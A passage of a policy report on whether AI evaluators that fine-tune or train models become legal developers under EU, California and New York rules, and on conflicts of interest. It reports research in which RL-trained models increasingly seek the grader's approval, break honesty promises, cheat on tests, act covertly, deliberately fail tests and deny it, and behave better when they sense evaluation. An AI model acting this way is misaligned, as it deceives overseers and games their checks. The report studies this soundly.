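For most of the analysis, the researchers converted each share, R, to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a share already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. For example, shares of 80% and 40% have odds of 4 and about 0.67. The first is six times the second, so the gap in log-odds is ln 6, or about 1.8.

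The method used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of the three model organisms was trying to please.

The researchers then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more and more as the run went on, though the strength of this trend varied between sets. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little.

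A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The 87% was close to the rate before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents mostly affected the late checkpoint when they led it to believe that the grader valued honesty. This suggests that its good behaviour depended on what it thought would earn a reward.

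The team also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

These results are quite strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they do not show how the released o3 would behave, because the checkpoints had no safety training. They also cover only coding tasks. In some settings the models often failed to recall the invented facts, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. The researchers matched the length and tone of the documents for each authority, but could not rule out that some other feature of the text favoured one side. OpenAI staff were co-authors, so this was joint research and not a third-party assessment.

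Each comparison between two authorities in the study required fine-tuning six copies of a model, because each of three coding styles had to be tried both ways round. These copies were made only for measurement, and a coding assistant with false beliefs about European law would have little commercial value. If training alone made an organisation a developer, Apollo would have become one through its part in this work.

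### The provider under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the party responsible for a general-purpose AI model is its "provider". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a provider as a party that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A company can therefore be the provider of a model it did not train. In the Commission's example, if B develops a model on behalf of A and A places it on the market, A is the provider.

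Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. This includes offering access over the internet, uploading the model to a public repository or copying it onto a customer's computers. It also includes using the model in an internal process that is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights.

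The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An evaluator could therefore train a deceptive model, test it and delete it without becoming a provider. Its position would be less certain if it published the weights. The Commission counts a public upload as placing a model on the market, but the Act also requires a commercial activity. The Commission does not explain in its guidelines how this applies to a non-profit that shares such a model with other researchers for free.

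The model must also be capable of a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether its training took more than 10^23 operations and whether it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is excluded even if its training took 10^24 operations. By the same reasoning, a monitor that can only rate how suspicious an action looks would probably be excluded. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

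Evaluators usually start from a model someone else trained. According to the guidelines, an organisation that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for the computing power used in the modification is one third of that used to train the original. If the organisation neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

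A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it as well, and the modifier takes on the extra duties for such models.

It is unsettled whether an organisation becomes a provider when a small amount of training greatly changes a model. The guidelines treat the one-third figure as a sign of significant change, which leaves room for exceptions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says more firmly that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing power. Yet the experiment on broken promises shows that a short round of fine-tuning can greatly change how a model behaves. A company that used a little fine-tuning to remove a powerful model's safeguards might therefore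 count as a provider under the guidelines' general principle but not under the wording of the FAQ. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

The European Commission treats later development by a model's original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI hired an evaluator to fine-tune one of its models, OpenAI would still be the provider. Fine-tuning through a developer's API for the evaluator's own purposes is harder to classify. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor, so an evaluator that sends training data to OpenAI and never receives the weights is less likely to count as a modifier than one that downloads an open model and changes it.

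### "Trained, or initiated the training of" in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any frontier developer, defined as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition applies whether or not the model is released and has no exception for research or non-profits. An evaluator that trained such a model purely as a test subject would be a frontier developer in California, but probably not a provider in the EU.

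Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and their transparency reports must describe the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

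Under this law, giving someone access to a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A lab can therefore let an outside evaluator test a model before release without having to publish the report at that point.

The operations counted towards the 10^26 threshold include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer.

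The rule is less clear when two organisations do the training. Suppose a company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an evaluator trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The evaluator's training took the model over the threshold, so one could argue that the evaluator is a frontier developer. But the definition also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the evaluator used only a fifth of that amount. The original company did not use enough either, so on this reading neither organisation would be a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model.

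The second reading seems closer to the text. It also avoids placing a frontier developer's duties on a small organisation that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a very large open model. However, it would let two companies stay below the threshold by dividing the work between them.

The word "initiated" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a company that has started but not finished a training run. It could also cover a client that orders a model and pays another organisation to train it. The requirement to use computing power does not clearly exclude the client, because paying for computing power could count as using it.

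### New York's lost transfer clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a rule for some of these cases. Under the 2025 bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, an organisation that trained a frontier model could transfer the full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, to someone else. If it kept none of those rights, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on the legal duties from then on. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* shows that the clause was still in the bill when it went to the governor. An evaluator that trained a model for a client could have passed on its duties this way, but only by giving up any rights it wanted to keep for research.

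The clause is not in the current law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), use California's wording on who is a frontier developer, its 10^26 threshold and its rule for counting later training, so they raise the same questions.

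The current law mentions transfers only in a filing rule. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the model changes, but it does not establish who the developer is afterwards. The organisation that trained the model still "has trained" it, even if it no longer has a copy and cannot see what the new owner is doing. A buyer that took no part in the training does not seem to meet the definition.

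Another part of the same section might still cover the buyer, because it allows penalties of $1,000 a day against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure. But the law does not define a large frontier model, and the duty to file a disclosure applies only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear whether a buyer that only operates the model could be penalised.

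The amended law exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. Evaluators have no exemption, and its definition of a "person" includes non-governmental organisations, so the law would cover a non-profit such as METR if it trained a large enough model.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is already open for large frontier developers, who must register by that date. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law, so it may be able to clear up some of these questions before a court has to.

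### A small job for a bank

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion weights for a bank, using 1 billion tokens of the bank's letters and procedures. The formula that Epoch AI uses for training (6 × weights × tokens) gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, that took 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the same formula. The evaluator's training used about 0.007% of that amount, far below the EU threshold of one third. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the share can also be found by dividing the evaluator's 1 billion tokens by the original 15 trillion, which gives 1 in 15,000. The evaluator would need to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

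The threshold would be much lower if the evaluator could not find or estimate the computing power used in the original training. Assuming the model had no systemic risk, the limit would be a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which the evaluator would reach with 79 billion tokens. The job for the bank would still use only about 1.3% of that limit. The reward-seeking experiments were even smaller. Fine-tuning all 120 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b on 20 million tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations.

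In California and New York, the relevant figure is the total of 6.3 × 10^24, about one sixteenth of the threshold, so neither the evaluator nor the bank is a frontier developer. In the EU, the original developer remains the provider of the model. If the bank builds the model into a system for its customers, it may become the provider of that system, a role for which the AI Act has separate rules.

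None of these laws would treat the evaluator as a developer even if it did many such jobs. A thousand jobs would take 4.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 7% of the computation used for the original model. But they could provide most of the organisation's income and take up most of its staff's time. It would then be a model developer in the ordinary sense, because it mainly trained models for other people to use. The legal thresholds are meant to identify organisations responsible for powerful models, and they do little to identify evaluators that have changed their line of business or acquired a conflict of interest through contract training.

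### A very large model for a client

Suppose the evaluator trains a new general-purpose language model from scratch for a client, using 2 × 10^26 operations. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on about 33 trillion tokens would take this much computation, which is 20 times the EU threshold for presumed systemic risk and twice the threshold in California and New York.

In the EU, if an evaluator develops a model for a client and the client releases it under its own name, the client is the provider. The client must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 operations. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run, so the client would need the evaluator's figures by then.

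However, another passage in the European Commission's guidelines suggests the opposite. If an upstream company develops a model and makes it available for the first time to a downstream company in the EU, the upstream company is the provider. Delivering the finished model to the client could fit this description, especially as the guidelines list copying a model onto a customer's computers as one way of placing it on the market.

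Most likely, this passage is about companies that supply their own models, while the example of A and B is about commissioned work. The legal definition supports this, since it requires the provider to place the model on the market under its own name or trademark. But the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, and a contract could easily fall between the two, for example if the evaluator keeps the right to sell the same model to others.

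The client's use of the model also matters. A bank that used it to decide on loans would probably be placing it on the market, because loan decisions affect people's rights. If the bank used it only for internal experiments, there might be no provider, unless delivering the model to the bank itself counted as placing it on the market.

In California and New York, the evaluator is a frontier developer because it trained the model. The client is also one if "initiated" includes ordering the training. This matters a lot when the evaluator is small. Suppose the evaluator earns $60 million a year and the client earns $20 billion. The evaluator is below the $500 million limit, so if it is the only developer, nobody has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. If the client is also a developer, it has to publish one.

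New York's amended act also limits the attorney general's civil penalties to large frontier developers, with maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The evaluator would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

A wealthy company could exploit a narrow reading of "initiated" by hiring small contractors to train its models, which is a good reason to read the word broadly. But a very broad reading could wrongly include a charity that donated money for a training run and had no say in it. A more sensible test than payment alone would be whether the client chose the model's purpose and could stop the training, but neither statute mentions these factors.

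| Law | Fine-tuning for the bank | Evaluator that trains the very large model | Client that orders the very large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Neither is the model's provider, under the one-third guideline | Provider if delivery counts as placing on the market (unsettled) | Provider if it releases the model under its own name |
| California SB 53 | Neither is a frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer if ordering counts as "initiating" (unsettled) |
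| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Neither is a frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer if ordering counts as "initiating" (unsettled) |

The deadline for the evaluator to publish its transparency report is also unclear. Handing a frontier model to a third party for use counts as deployment in both states, so the report would normally be due by delivery, even if the client planned to keep the model private. But a client that initiated the training may be a developer of the model rather than a third party. The evaluator and the client could agree in their contract who prepares the report, but neither statute has a provision that such an agreement would relieve either of them of its own duties.

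## Whether an organisation that trains models for clients can also assess them

An evaluator that fine-tunes a model for a bank takes on few legal duties as a developer, but the bank may later ask the same evaluator whether the model is safe to use. Self-review, client dependence and leakage can each compromise that assessment. These problems need different remedies, and some remain even when the evaluator did not train the model it assesses.

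### Self-review, client dependence and leakage

Self-review means assessing something one helped to build. If the bank's model gives customers wrong information about their loans, the cause may be the letters the evaluator chose as training data, and the evaluator's staff would then have to report their own mistake. They could also fail to notice it, because people who overlooked a problem while training a model may overlook it again while testing the model.

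Client dependence arises when an evaluator assesses a company whose business it wants to keep. Evaluation fees create the same incentive, but training contracts can be much larger. If a lab pays an evaluator $500,000 a year for evaluations and $5 million for training, a harsh report puts $5.5 million at risk. Counting only the evaluation fees would capture one eleventh of that amount.

Leakage happens when test material becomes training material, which was one of the worries about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. For example, a model might solve 40% of tasks it has never seen and 90% of tasks it has trained on. If 50 tasks from a 200-task test ended up in its training data, its score would rise from 40% to 52.5%. An evaluator can cause leakage by reusing its best test tasks in training work for a client. Leakage can also happen without a training contract. Truong, Wang and colleagues point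 out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that anyone who tests a model over an API has to send the questions to its developer, who can log them.

Self-review mostly disappears when the evaluator assesses a model other than the one it trained. It returns if that model is a later version of the one it trained, or if both rely on the same data, grader or safeguard. Client dependence remains if the same client built both models. If a rival of the client built the other model, the evaluator may instead have an incentive to assess it harshly, because the client would be pleased to see the rival do badly. Leakage depends on who has had access to the test material, so it can distort a comparison between two labs even if the evaluator trained neither lab's model and only sold tasks to one of them.

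| An evaluator that trained a model for lab A assesses | Self-review | Client dependence | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | Yes | Yes | Likely, unless it kept the test tasks apart |
| Another of lab A's models | Only if the two share data, methods or weights | Yes | Possible |
| Lab B's model | Usually not | Not on lab B, but a bad result might please lab A | Possible, and it would favour lab A in a comparison |

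Using different staff for training and assessment can reduce self-review, and writing fresh test tasks can reduce leakage. Neither does much to reduce client dependence, since everyone in the organisation is worse off if a large customer leaves.

### Scale AI's several roles

By early 2025, Scale AI was combining almost every kind of work that could create a conflict of interest. It sold training data to labs and fine-tuned models for customers, including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for American national security work. It also ranked the labs' models on its SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab.

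In February 2025 Scale AI took on a government role as well, announcing an agreement to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. Under the agreement, model builders of any size could voluntarily take the tests through Scale and choose whether to share the results with government institutes. The government would save the cost of building its own testing infrastructure. Scale also said that builders could use the results to improve their models before release. That is an ordinary benefit of testing, but Scale sold the data that builders would need for such improvements, so a poor score in mathematics, for example, could help it sell more data.

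Scale would have been conducting a self-review if it had assessed Defense Llama. Its ranking of GPT-4o was not a self-review, but OpenAI was a Scale customer, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* showed with a screenshot from Scale's website. The paper suggested that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" listing such ties.

To limit leakage, Scale kept SEAL's questions unpublished and blocked models that might already have been exposed to them through an API. Truong and colleagues still concluded that the company's two roles compromised its tests. The training data it sold could resemble the test tasks even if no question appeared in both, and the same annotators might write training answers and judge test answers. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions private while publishing what it measures and the evidence that it measures this. Outsiders could then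 look for signs that the benchmark favours what the company teaches its clients' models, although they could not compare individual questions.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* tried to measure the effect of shared annotators with a simulation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the annotators of two competing data vendors. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one model on each set. Both fine-tuned models then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged which answers were better. Neither simulated vendor had leaked any test questions.

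| Judge | Wins for the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Wins for the model trained on Claude's answers | Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 | 1,003 and 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 | 959 and 1,040 |

When the judge changed, the GPT-4o-trained model went from a 7-point lead to an 81-point deficit. The paper reports a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. The experiment therefore can't tell which judge was biased. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4o was nearly fair and Claude favoured the model it had trained. If the Claude-trained model really was better by the margin Claude gave it, GPT-4o was the biased judge. Human annotators might also behave differently from language models. The simulation does establish that a vendor's preferences alone can tilt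 a ranking, even if the vendor doesn't cheat or leak any questions.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with the company, and OpenAI also wound down its contracts. Scale remained a separate legal entity and Meta's shares carried no votes, but Meta, which competed with nearly every lab on Scale's leaderboards, now owned almost half of the company. A rule about contract training alone would have missed this change in ownership, which had nothing to do with how many models Scale trained.

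### RL environments and Mechanize

An organisation that trains no models can also have these conflicts if it sells RL environments, which are simulated settings with tasks and an automatic grader. The setting might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with hundreds of tasks such as making a table of revenue by region. An evaluator runs a model through the tasks and reports its scores. Training a model in the same environment differs only in that the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights.

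Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. They found that labs use environments for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking and as a source of good solutions for fine-tuning. An employee of one start-up estimated that demand for training was 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, a company that serves both markets will earn most of its money from training.

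Companies that sell environments do not always know how customers use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how customers divided their use between reinforcement learning and collecting model solutions. An evaluator that sells an environment to a lab as a test therefore needs a contract that forbids training on it and a way to check that the lab complies.

Evaluation tasks can also become useful for training as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task if it fails every attempt or succeeds at every attempt. Several interviewees wanted training tasks to have a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping tasks once the rate reaches around 70%. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities may prefer tasks that no current model can do, so that it notices when one succeeds. Labs are then likely to want the task for training, just as the evaluator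 starts to learn something from it.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to the interviews, so an organisation tempted to sell a set of 228 tasks, the size of METR's, could charge roughly $46,000 to $456,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. Exclusivity also changes the harm that leakage does, because selling the tasks to every lab raises all the scores and exaggerates progress in general, while selling them to only one lab moves its models up the ranking undeservedly.

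Mechanize shows how closely the skills for training and assessing models overlap. Tamay Besiroglu, who had defended Epoch AI during the FrontierMath dispute, founded the company in April 2025 with two others from Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Its stated aim is to automate all work, and it sells RL environments to labs. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic. Some critics took the company's founding as a sign that Epoch AI's research had been helping capability work all along.

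Mechanize is a separate company, so its founders' departure from Epoch AI does not make Epoch AI a developer or a supplier of training material. Mechanize could have a conflict of interest without training a model. If it published a safety ranking of its customers' models, it would face client dependence and leakage, even though the customers had done all the training. Under a definition based only on whether an organisation trains models, that ranking would be no more suspect than one from METR.

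### How Apollo and OpenAI trained models against covert behaviour

Self-review is harder to avoid when training is meant to make models safer. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Bronson Schoen and colleagues. The paper examines whether training can stop a model from acting covertly, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the model's task, such as by failing a test on purpose and then denying it.

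The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini using deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about a written set of principles before it acts. The main principle here was to take no covert actions. The model first produced answers with the principles in its prompt. A grader selected the good answers, and the researchers trained the model on these with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it had to recall them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a grader that had access to the principles rewarded the model for following them.

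The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, designed to differ from the training scenarios.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 32-fold |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |

These are large reductions, but part of the improvement may come from the models recognising tests. After training, the models' reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. A model that had previously learned a hidden goal still misbehaved under further attacks after the new training. All of this relied on being able to read the models' reasoning, which may not remain possible.

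Apollo was assessing a method that it had helped to develop, so this was self-review. The study handled this quite well, because the test scenarios differed from the training scenarios, the paper reported the failures prominently, and both organisations' involvement was clear. It works as joint research, but a reader who wanted a third-party verdict on the method would need a separate assessment.

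The problem becomes harder if OpenAI uses such training in a later product and asks Apollo to test that product for deception. Apollo might have had no part in producing the new weights, but a finding that the model had learned to hide its deception would also count against Apollo's own method. Leakage could persist too, because a model could learn what this kind of test looks like without seeing any of its questions.

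Evaluators should not be discouraged from helping to fix the problems they find. A second evaluator could test the fix while Apollo kept testing models for other problems.

### What accountants and inspectors may do

After the collapse of Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars the auditor of a listed company from providing certain other services to that company while auditing it, including keeping its books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audits and acting as its management. The auditor may provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

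An accounting firm may design a financial system for company A and audit company B, but it may not do both for the same company. If the same rule applied to AI, an evaluator could not assess any of a lab's models while training models for that lab, but it could still assess other labs.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on the Act to argue that IVOs should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. In their scheme, an IVO would describe each fault and the evidence needed to show that the company had fixed it, but the company would have to work out the fix itself.

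ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for organisations that inspect such things as lifts and pressure vessels. Its 2012 edition distinguishes three types of inspection body:

- Type A bodies are independent third parties. They may not design, make, supply, install or maintain the items they inspect, or belong to a company that does.
- Type B bodies are separate units that inspect only for their own parent organisation.
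- Type C bodies belong to organisations that make or supply such items, but they may also inspect for outsiders. They need safeguards that keep inspection apart from the other work, and the same person may not both make and inspect an item.

METR would resemble a type A body, and a lab's internal test team a type B. An evaluator that also trains models for clients would be type C. It could still inspect, but customers would know it was not type A. This is an attractive feature of the standard because it labels mixed organisations accurately instead of simply banning them.

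Type A is stricter than Sarbanes-Oxley in that it also restricts work for companies the inspector will never inspect. Guidance from ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, takes "the items inspected" to mean the kinds of item in the inspector's accredited scope, so an inspector of pressure vessels can't make them for anyone. An AI evaluator whose scope was simply "AI models" would therefore lose type A status for all its evaluations if it trained a small model for a bank, but the job would not affect its status if its scope were "general-purpose models above 10^26 operations".

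### What the rules for AI assessors permit

The clearest rule against self-review is in California's AB 1405, whose enacted text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, including anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". If an evaluator fine-tuned a model for a bank, it could not later audit that model for the bank. Nor could it audit a safeguard for a lab if it had materially helped design that safeguard. The law sets no time limit on this bar, but a person who worked on the subject of the audit as the company's employee can join the audit team after 12 months.

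The bank's model would still seem to be the auditor's own work if the bank sold it to an insurer and the insurer asked the same evaluator for an audit. The evaluator would not have built the model "for the auditee", but the law introduces those words with "including", so they are only examples.

AB 1405 also forbids an audit if the auditor has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The law exempts reasonable payment for the audit itself, but not payment for other services. An evaluator with a $5 million training contract with a lab would probably have to turn down an audit of that lab, even if the audit concerned a different model, though a $20,000 contract might not disqualify it.

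The law governs only "covered" audits, which examine the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit of a lab's plan for managing catastrophic risk under SB 53 would probably be covered, while a capability test like METR's probably would not. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules automatically satisfy the law's independence requirements. Those rules also address self-review, so accountants still face limits on what they can audit, but two firms that had done the same work for a lab could face different independence standards.

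SB 813, which governs designation as an IVO, leaves the question more open. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria, and must consider whether an applicant manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from that company, as long as no payment depends on the result. This would prevent a lab from promising an evaluator a training contract in return for a good report. The agency must also consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the assessed company. That phrase omits financial dependence, although financial relationships must not affect the IVO's judgement. Contract training would therefore not automatically disqualify an applicant, but the agency could make it a ground for refusal.

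The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses a different test, under which a large frontier developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define the term, but it plainly covers shares, so Meta could not hire Scale AI while owning 49% of the company. OpenAI perhaps could, although a competitor would own almost half of its auditor.

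A training contract is harder to classify. In ordinary usage, a supplier does not have a financial interest in its customer as a shareholder does. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill as forbidding any financial interest other than payment for the audit. On that reading, income from training could disqualify the auditor. The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which might include a rule against self-review that the Act itself does not state. The auditor's report must disclose participants' conflicts of interest.

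Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to having independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, with some exceptions. The Code defines evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control. An evaluator that earned half its income from training a signatory's models would fail this test for that signatory, but one that earned 1% that way probably would not. Assessing a different model from the same company would not change either result, because the test concerns dependence on the company. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

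Other schemes leave more to the officials who approve assessors. Connecticut's HB 5222 lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five organisations for a pilot, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, describes the scheme as voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues add that companies whose systems pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Companies would therefore have a lot to gain from a lenient IVO, so the department has reason to ask applicants about their other business with the companies they would assess.

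The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Whether a company that trains models for clients could carry out these assessments would depend on the licence conditions. Those conditions would matter more under a separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A company harmed by a biased assessment would then have little chance of suing. Ohio's HB 628 looks stricter than either because its voluntary licence would require independence from the AI industry. An evaluator that earns most of its income from training labs' models could hardly meet that condition.

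| Rule | Would contract training disqualify the assessor? | For which clients or models? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Yes for its own work, and probably if the contract is large | The model it trained, and any covered audit of a major training client |
| California SB 813 | Not automatically | The agency's criteria will decide |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unsettled, because the Act does not define "financial interest" | The large developer that pays for the training |
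| Connecticut HB 5222 | Depends on the department's approval | Applicants for the pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Depends on the licence conditions | IVOs assessing very large developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the evaluator depends on the income | The signatory that pays for the training |

Two industry proposals for embedded or independent evaluators also differ on this point. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer and that the individual reviewers should have no major conflicts. A company could meet the second condition by assigning the review to people who do not work on its training contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum's bar on other significant business would rule out a company with a large training contract, even if separate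 staff conducted the review.

The independence clauses in California and Illinois don't mention leakage of test material. The Illinois Act lets developers protect their secrets by restricting auditors' note-taking and copying, but it has no matching protection for auditors' test questions. An evaluator could satisfy every rule on ownership and payment and still sell a past test to the developer as training data. A simple addition would be a duty to disclose whether any test material, or anything closely based on it, has gone to a developer.

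### The case for letting builders assess

The best argument against strict separation is that people who build models know how models fail. One such failure is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of an RL environment, and one founder described many rounds of revision before a grader could withstand it. Someone who has spent months closing such loopholes will probably notice them in a safety test too. Expertise also seems to transfer the other way, since one researcher thought the best people to build training tasks were those who make benchmarks that get used.

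However, an evaluator becomes dependent on clients by selling training to them, and it can gain this knowledge in other ways. It can train models for its own research or hire people from labs, with a waiting period like the one in AB 1405. This doesn't replace all of the experience, because training a small research model teaches little about running a frontier lab's systems.

A second objection is that strict bans would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues write that qualified evaluators are few and that many are lab staff or people the labs hire. The EU Code allows for this shortage by letting a signatory go ahead without an external evaluator if it searched early and could not find a qualified one. Too strict a ban could therefore leave a model with no external evaluation, which would be worse than an evaluation by a competent organisation with a slight conflict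 of interest.

How much a ban reduces the number of available evaluators depends on its form. If there were ten qualified evaluators and four of them also trained models, each for a different lab, a general ban like type A's would leave six evaluators for every lab. A rule like Sarbanes-Oxley's would leave nine for each of those four labs and all ten for any other. The narrower rule preserves more capacity and still separates each lab from the evaluator it pays for training. Its advantage is smaller if the training contracts are concentrated in a few labs. If all four evaluators worked for the same lab, that lab would have six left, as under the general ban.

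The narrower rule would also let evaluators assess their clients' rivals. Disclosure would help, especially for published rankings, where a client benefits when a rival is ranked lower. To enlarge the pool of evaluators further, Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting several organisations carry out an assessment together, with one accountable for the result. An organisation with a training contract could then contribute specialist knowledge without deciding the result, although the lead evaluator would have to check any part of its work that concerned its client.

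Such arrangements matter less while most assessments are voluntary. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expected California's laws to be a first step towards more required audits. As audits become compulsory, labs will need more evaluators, and those evaluators will have more reason to keep their training work small or give it up.

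## Six possible definitions and their trade-offs

A regulator can stop an evaluator from assessing clients whose models it helps train without deciding whether the evaluator is also a developer. Donors, journalists and job-seekers often still want to know whether it is one, and "developer" can reasonably be defined in at least six ways. The definitions below were written for this report, but four borrow from an existing law or standard.

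1. Main output: an organisation is an evaluator if it spends more than half of its staff time assessing AI models, and a developer if it spends more than half training models for use or release.
2. Main income: an organisation is an evaluator if more than half of its income pays for assessing AI models, and a developer if more than half pays for training models or for using models it has trained.
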